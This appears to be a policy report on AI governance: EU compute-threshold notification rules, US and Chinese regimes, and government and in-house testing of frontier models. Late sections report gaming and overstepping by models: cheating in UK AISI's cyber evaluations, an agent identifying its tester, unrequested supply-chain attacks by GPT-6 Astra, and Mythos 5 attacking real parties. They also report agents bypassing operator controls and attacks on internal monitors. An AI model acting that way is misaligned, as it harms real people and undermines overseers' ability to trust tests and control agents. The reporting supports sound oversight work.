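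The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their total computation before they start the main training run, so the two-week period can begin before training starts. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

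The notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. The developer can choose the method, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the true figure should be between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.0 × 10²⁵.

This is much more precise than most outside estimates. Suppose Epoch AI estimates that a closed model used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. If Epoch AI's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is 85% for an estimate labelled "Confident", 69% for "Likely" and 63% for "Speculative".

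Developers of models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP don't have to notify anyone, but many still have to keep records. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer must record the model's training compute in its technical documentation, and the Commission can ask to see that documentation. This duty doesn't apply to all 521 models in Epoch AI's database that reached or may have reached 10²³ FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. Open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from this documentation if they meet certain conditions.

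### Checking a planned training run

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The usual shortcut for language models gives the compute for the main run:

6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The company can check this against its hardware plan, which is to use 5,000 H100 chips for 49 days (about 4.23 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

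5,000 × 4.23 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Both results are below 10²⁵, so the company might conclude that it has nothing to notify. But one trillion of the training tokens are synthetic, which means that another model wrote them. The company had a model with 300 billion parameters write five trillion tokens and kept only the best trillion. Under the guidelines, it has to count the compute for all five trillion, including the text it threw away. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter:

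2 × 300 billion × 5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is now 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company has to notify the Commission. If it had counted only the text it kept, it would have calculated 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and overlooked the requirement.

If the company finishes this calculation on 1 March and plans to start training on 1 April, its notification is due by 15 March. The Commission would then know about the model more than two months before the main run ended on 20 May.

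A company whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute, even after it releases the model. If the total were 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the company later used another 1.5 × 10²⁴ to improve the model, the new total would cross the threshold and the company would have to notify the Commission.

The same model could easily appear below the threshold in a public database. An outsider who knew its parameter count and number of training tokens would estimate 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because neither number reflects the discarded text.

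### Where the count stops

Epoch AI acknowledges that it is hard to say which compute belongs in a model's training total if other models helped to train it. The European Commission had to decide, because the total can determine a company's legal duties. Its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which should include the compute used to generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

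The exceptions are large. A company can leave out failed experiments and research that only helped its staff learn to train models better. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so even an accurate notification reveals little about a company's total compute use.

Synthetic data that anyone can access doesn't count either, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. In the example above, the company could apparently get back below the threshold by publishing all five trillion tokens. Few companies would give away valuable training data to avoid a notification, but under this rule two identical models can have different totals.

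Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, is a more important exception. The small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the large one. If a company spends 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a large model and 4 × 10²⁴ on a small one that imitates it, the small model stays below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from the large one.

The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to the law firm Steptoe, such a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. DeepSeek added less than 20% to V3's compute to make R1, so another company making the same big change would have stayed below that limit. The European Commission says that few modifications currently reach the limit and that it may change its approach.

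### Disputing the presumption

A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model isn't one of the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. It has to provide evidence, such as benchmark results, or a forecast of them if training hasn't finished. The European Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, parameters and training data. A company that disputes its classification may therefore reveal much more to the Commission than one that only notifies it.

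Planned safeguards aren't a valid reason for an exemption, because the Commission considers the risk to exist whether or not the developer has reduced it. The developer must follow the rules while the Commission decides whether to grant the exemption.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. This power matters for distilled models and unusually efficient ones. But the Commission won't have received a notification about such a model, so someone has to notice it first.

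The same problem arises if a company illegally fails to notify the Commission. The Commission can still classify the model and fine the company, but only if it finds out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online tool that lets employees report violations in confidence. Public databases could also help. If Epoch AI estimated that a model had used 10²⁶ FLOP and its developer had sent no notification, officials would have good reason to ask why.

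### What reaches the public

Developers report the compute figure to the Commission through a confidential system, and the Commission does not publish it. The public should at least learn the names of the models, because *Article 52*, as posted online by the European Commission, requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

It isn't clear whether the Commission has published this list. Neither its page on the article nor its main page for developers, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions a published version. The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, so the Commission has had time to receive many notifications.

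The list would be useful to trackers even without compute figures. If a closed model appeared on it because of its compute, Epoch AI would know that the total was above 10²⁵ FLOP and could rule out any part of a speculative estimate below that. For this to work, the list would have to give the reason for each entry, since the Commission can also add models below the threshold.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The summary can help copyright holders find out whether a company used their work, but it doesn't measure compute.

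### The first year of enforcement

The EU's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

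The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, is adding 38 staff to monitor companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). That is more than twice the 15 that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed for an American reporting office, although the European staff have a much broader job.

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, external testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data and hadn't joined informal talks with the AI Office.

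The Commission didn't initially name the recipients. A later news agency report, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic in connection with attacks that their models carried out during tests. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says these replies were about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links the figure of 30 to training data and copyright. Mondaq's account is more detailed, so it is uncertain how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

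None of these accounts mentions a request for compute figures. The Commission could ask for them, because the law lets it demand any documentation it needs to check compliance. So far it has apparently used its new powers mainly to find out how companies manage risks and where they get their data.

### State laws in America and a public list in China

Since the federal order ended, American states have passed their own laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and send the office a summary of their risk assessments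 for models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, most of which apply from 1 January 2027, and it allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Who has to report under both laws depends on compute, but neither law requires developers to state how much compute they used. If a company follows California's rules, outsiders may be able to infer that it has passed 10²⁶ operations, but not by how much.

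| Rule | Compute threshold | What the government learns about compute | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023–2025 | 10²⁶ operations for most models | Current and planned training runs, and the location and capacity of large clusters | Before or during training | No reports |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The estimated total and how the developer calculated it | Within two weeks of the developer knowing, possibly before training | Names of models, once the Commission publishes its list |
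| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No figure | – | Safety procedures and reports on new models |

In China, companies must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public if it could influence public opinion, regardless of how much compute they used. The Cyberspace Administration of China then adds the service's name, company, province and date to a public list, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. The list has no compute figures and covers services rather than models, so it is a better guide to how many companies offer AI in China than to how advanced their models are.

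### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed threshold applies to more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow fivefold annually. At that rate, a threshold equal to today's largest run would be a fifth of the largest run in one year and 1/125 in three. The EU threshold is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and a fiftieth of its estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025.

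In May 2025 Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. It first estimated the size of the largest future training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010. The three scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them train very large models:

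| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

This projection is hard to check against the number of models so far. Epoch AI's list up to September 2025 includes at least three models above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Any public count for 2026 is too low because compute figures for closed models are missing. A regulator that received notifications could count these models properly, but the US government gave up that ability when it revoked its order.

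Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 didn't require a new main training run. The EU rules similarly treat everything a developer builds from the same main run as one model, so the projection is a reasonable guide to the Commission's future workload. In the median scenario, the total number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP nearly doubles each year between 2027 and 2030, with almost 120 new models released in 2030. If developers offered all of them in the EU, the AI Office would have about three new models for each of its 38 new staff that year, even if the Commission had raised its threshold tenfold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

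Reading 120 notifications a year is easy, but the EU also requires a risk assessment for each model. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and developers of ordinary models can dispute their classification. Raising the threshold would take the Commission and developers less work than settling dozens of disputes one by one.

A threshold that moved with the industry would not need constant revision. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, so a threshold set at that level would keep the workload manageable. But a company can't know before training whether its model will exceed a tenth of a competitor's secret total. The government would have to regularly publish the threshold as a number, which it could base on the confidential notifications.

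### Capable models below the threshold

Better training methods can bring the computation needed to train a very capable model below a fixed threshold. DeepSeek's R1, one of the best-known reasoning models of early 2025, was trained with an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

The growing number of large models is a reason to raise the threshold, while better efficiency is a reason to lower it. Which matters more depends on the purpose of the rule. If a government wants to follow the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models use more computation. But if it fears a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, because the ability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less computation. The number of models above the threshold would then grow even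 faster.

Compute used after training weakens the link further. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that both the EU and the former American thresholds ignore inference. A developer could train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem, or have it try many times and pick the best answer. Ansari suggests, as an illustration only, that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁶ in this way. The EU does count inference that produces training data, as in the example of the planned run, but not the computing that a finished model does for its users.

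The AI researcher Sara Hooker made a broader criticism in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. How people use a model also affects what it can do. GPT-5 supports part of this argument, since it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5 would have passed the old American threshold.

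Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds the same year. They argued that training compute, though an imperfect measure of risk, was the best one available for deciding which models to examine further. It roughly tracks capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. In their view, crossing a threshold should trigger notification and further tests, whose results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

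Hooker's examples of weak models above a threshold do little to undermine this defence, because an unnecessary notification is almost no burden to a developer. Capable models below the threshold are a bigger problem, since no notification prompts anyone to test them. The defence also fits the American order better than the EU rules. Under the order, developers mainly had to report information, whereas a developer that passes the EU threshold must also immediately assess and reduce risks. A threshold that triggers more duties places a greater burden on developers whose models it wrongly includes.

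Belfield argued for thresholds on the assumption that more compute would keep producing better models, and accepted that the argument would be much weaker if better algorithms changed this. Later authors have mostly kept the threshold but given it a smaller role. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and colleagues, who support thresholds as a practical tool but want governments to combine them with capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues proposed a way to define, measure and update the EU threshold, but left the problem of inference open.

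The EU already has part of such a combined system, since the Commission can classify a model by its capabilities even if its compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. To classify a model like R1 this way, the Commission would need evidence of what the model can do, which a better compute estimate wouldn't provide.

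## Governments testing models themselves

The European Commission could classify a model by its capabilities only after somebody had tested it. Britain has set up an institute for such tests, UK AISI, and the United States has set up another, CAISI. Both can download and test open-weight models without permission, but they need developers' cooperation to test closed models before release.

### How UK AISI gets access to models

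The British government founded UK AISI in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. In about two years its staff studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and it also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. It had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It sometimes has access to more than the models. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that leading AI companies use to catch misbehaviour by their agents.

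Government testers can get access that no paying customer has, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to cooperate. Up to the end of October 2026, every closed model that UK AISI named in the titles and summaries of its blog posts came from Anthropic or OpenAI. UK AISI may have tested others without announcing it. But if the most cautious companies are also the most willing to take part, its published results could miss the models that most need testing.

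### A trend in hacking skills

UK AISI measures progress in hacking with the same kind of time horizon that METR uses for software, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. Staff timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success.

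In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The last column below applies each rate to a model with a horizon of 16 minutes:

| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× | 45 minutes |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9× | 94 minutes |

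Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate predicted. UK AISI couldn't tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If the November estimate included earlier, slower years, the drop in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 overstates how much progress had accelerated. But the February figure doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out any one gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

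UK AISI also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. METR's tasks are different, so the comparison is a useful check on a public record that otherwise depends mostly on METR. But the two groups use the same general method, so an error in it could affect both.

Like METR, UK AISI has run out of hard tasks. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt.

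UK AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep success rates low enough to measure. It allows up to 100 million in its larger simulations, and found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so the cap probably makes progress look slower than it is. That distortion is acceptable for comparing models on equal terms, but a determined attacker wouldn't keep to the limit.

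### What public benchmarks didn't show

Testing a model on separate hacking tasks doesn't show whether it can carry out a whole attack, so UK AISI built two simulated company networks. Attacking one of them takes 32 steps, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all. A later version succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in three. That gap is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The networks also had no active defences, and the models started with access to them, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company.

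The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack on the other network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Developers keep training a model after they name it, so a public benchmark that lists one score per name can miss later improvements. UK AISI saw this improvement because Anthropic provided the newer version.

Benchmarks usually test a model alone, but governments also need to know what people can do with the model's help. In UK AISI's biology research, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write workable laboratory instructions for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Such studies need volunteers, laboratories and expert supervision, so they are too slow and expensive for most independent trackers.

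UK AISI has also tested what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A capability score wouldn't reveal this difference, because it measures whether a model can do what it is told. UK AISI published the result even though it depends on OpenAI's goodwill. This is some evidence that it is willing to publish unfavorable findings, though outsiders can't know what it has chosen not to publish.

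The results of these tests can be misleading. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a successful run doesn't always mean the model did the task as intended. In another experiment, an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified UK AISI by name and worked out who was operating it. A model that can tell who is testing it might behave differently than it would for an ordinary user.

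Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. During a routine cyber test in 2026, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's later investigation found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. UK AISI disclosed the incident and has since changed its security. Governments that test dangerous models need secure facilities as well as good tests.

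### How CAISI scored a Chinese model

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows how the American institute works. Because the model's weights were public, staff could run it on rented Nvidia chips without the developer's help. They used DeepSeek's recommended settings and first reproduced one of the company's published results to check their setup.

CAISI (2026) scored the models on nine benchmarks in five subjects. It puts models and tasks on a joint scale, much as Epoch AI does for the ECI, but it uses the results on individual tasks where Epoch AI uses a model's score on a whole benchmark. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

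chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI doesn't estimate a slope for each task, so it treats every task as separating strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It gives equal weight to each subject and to each benchmark within a subject. It then scales the scores so that a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by:

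3^(460 ÷ 200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 999, should succeed about 75% of the time. The gaps in the raw scores look smaller, partly because most benchmarks include tasks that every model solves:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
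| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Programming | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |

For multi-step tasks, CAISI ran every model with the same simple agent program from Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. CAISI also limited the number of tokens per task, for example to 1 million on PortBench, with some kinds of token counting more than others. These conditions make the comparison fair but can lower the scores. CAISI's results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other testers, so they are best compared only with each other.

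By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, but did much worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions aren't public. The scores alone don't show whether this is because DeepSeek trained the model on material close to the public tests or because the model is really better at mathematics than at long programming tasks.

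CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which protects against picking the tests that make a Chinese model look bad. This matters because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and some of its supporters want it to help American companies compete. But outsiders can't check PortBench for mistakes because its questions are secret, which stops developers from training on them.

UK AISI's tests provide a partial check on CAISI's eight-month estimate. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap is smaller, but UK AISI tested only hacking, while CAISI combined five subjects. Either estimate would be a defensible answer to a minister who asked how far behind China was.

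CAISI also compared costs, which the ECI leaves out. It matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as the American model closest in price and ability, and added up the cost of running each model on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Prices per token alone don't determine what a task costs, because models use different numbers of tokens. For example, a task might need 20,000 tokens of new input, 500,000 tokens of text that the model has already processed, and 30,000 tokens of output. At the developers' prices, it would cost 14.6 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 18.8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 45,000 output tokens for the same answer, it would cost 19.9 cents, more than GPT-5.4 mini.

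### What CAISI can afford

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. A minimal version, with basic tests and little contact with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million.

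To get these figures, the think tank listed CAISI's tasks, estimated the staff for each and assumed a cost of about $350,000 per person. Of the four kinds of work that it listed, developing tests and standards would cost the most:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | $13.7 million |
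| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Management, support staff, computing, contracts and other costs | about $32 million |

The Institute for Progress's estimate assumes that a finished set of tests will last for many years, which would let the engineers who built it move on to other work. UK AISI's hacking tasks and many public benchmarks became too easy much sooner than that, so CAISI would probably have to keep paying for new ones, and the estimate may be too low in this respect. A sceptic might still expect it to be too high, because the institute supports a larger CAISI and based the estimate partly on conversations with organisations that test AI.

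The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to testing as Britain does. This comparison isn't very informative, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the government.

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI for the financial year that began in October 2026, close to the cost of the minimal version. There is no sign that CAISI received it. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, still puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The loan covered only the two previous years, so CAISI now has less money than before unless something replaced it.

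CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has filled in since. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

CAISI still contributes to some published work. In the autumn the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions are secret, so that developers can't train on them, and that Scale AI has tested about 30 models. But a new benchmark doesn't replace CAISI's own reports. If CAISI no longer publishes comparisons like the one with DeepSeek, the public can't learn from it whether the eight-month gap is growing or shrinking.

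### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the main role in testing to the intelligence and security agencies instead of CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking skills and a voluntary framework for companies, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

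A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA makes the final decision. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access. After that, the developer can release the model early to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have it.

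The 30-day access period was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A shorter period delays the release less but leaves less time for tests and repairs. The government may also spend the 30 days testing a version that the developer later improves, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Unless the framework covers later versions, the public could receive a more capable model than the one the government approved.

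The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance before release, according to Pillsbury (2026), another law firm. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or release a model whatever the tests find. TechTarget (2026) questions how voluntary participation will be for companies that sell to the federal government. A company that wants government contracts may find it harder to refuse than one without them.

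### Who checks a secret test?

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House hadn't disclosed the document, the measures used in the tests or the date when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

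There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, and attackers could learn from realistic hacking tasks. But tests often contain mistakes, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. Because UK AISI publishes its methods, readers know that its longest horizons depend on six tasks. If the NSA's benchmark had similar weaknesses, very few people would be able to notice.

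These reasons don't apply to the framework. A company could know how long the government keeps a model, who sees it and how to appeal, without learning any test questions. Publishing the rules would also let outsiders judge whether the government treats all developers alike.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff experienced in classified work, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

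This would probably catch technical mistakes. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the government, because these centres depend on government contracts and already work with the agencies whose tests they would check. It also wouldn't let the public see the results.

The Federation's other proposal, which is easier to carry out, is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the tests. A company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors could gain a commercial advantage as well as better security, and without public criteria nobody can tell whether officials chose it for a good reason.

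### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After a summer of incidents with AI agents, the government turned to the companies' own controls. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and oversight by the company's board.

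The accord is voluntary, and AP reports that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. Still, Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can influence what legally counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If an unaudited model caused damage, for example, the victims might argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor. But that argument would come after the harm, and it wouldn't give the government regular measurements.

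On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

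CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has meanwhile moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

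Critics told AP that political appointees might change or suppress inconvenient findings. Others hoped the move would bring CAISI more attention and money. The lack of published evaluations makes it hard to tell which is happening. If CAISI published its results regularly, outsiders could at least notice a sudden gap or an odd change in its conclusions.

The government has also asked companies to report more. On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass their operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should share information about such incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA. With enough reports, officials could see whether incidents were becoming more common. But a company that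 reports every near miss would look worse than one that reports none, which may discourage reporting, so a rising count might only mean that more companies had started to cooperate.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

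Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those with the least access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the top level, with access close to an employee's. It can also publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model design. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

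That last right is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing. But they still can't check a conclusion without the evidence for it, and METR's report on Anthropic's pace of progress already had this problem.

Anthropic has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic requires that evaluators not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A firm that builds a large business with Anthropic may find it hard to stay financially independent of it. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

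Evaluators with employee-like access can follow a model through training, which the 30 days in the executive order don't allow. They can also question the staff who made the decisions. But the companies can restrict or end that access, as AP notes, and each company chooses its own evaluators. If METR worked at Anthropic and a different firm worked at OpenAI, with different access and different tests, nobody could compare their findings. A government institute could compare models across companies by running the same tests on all of them, provided that every company gave it access.
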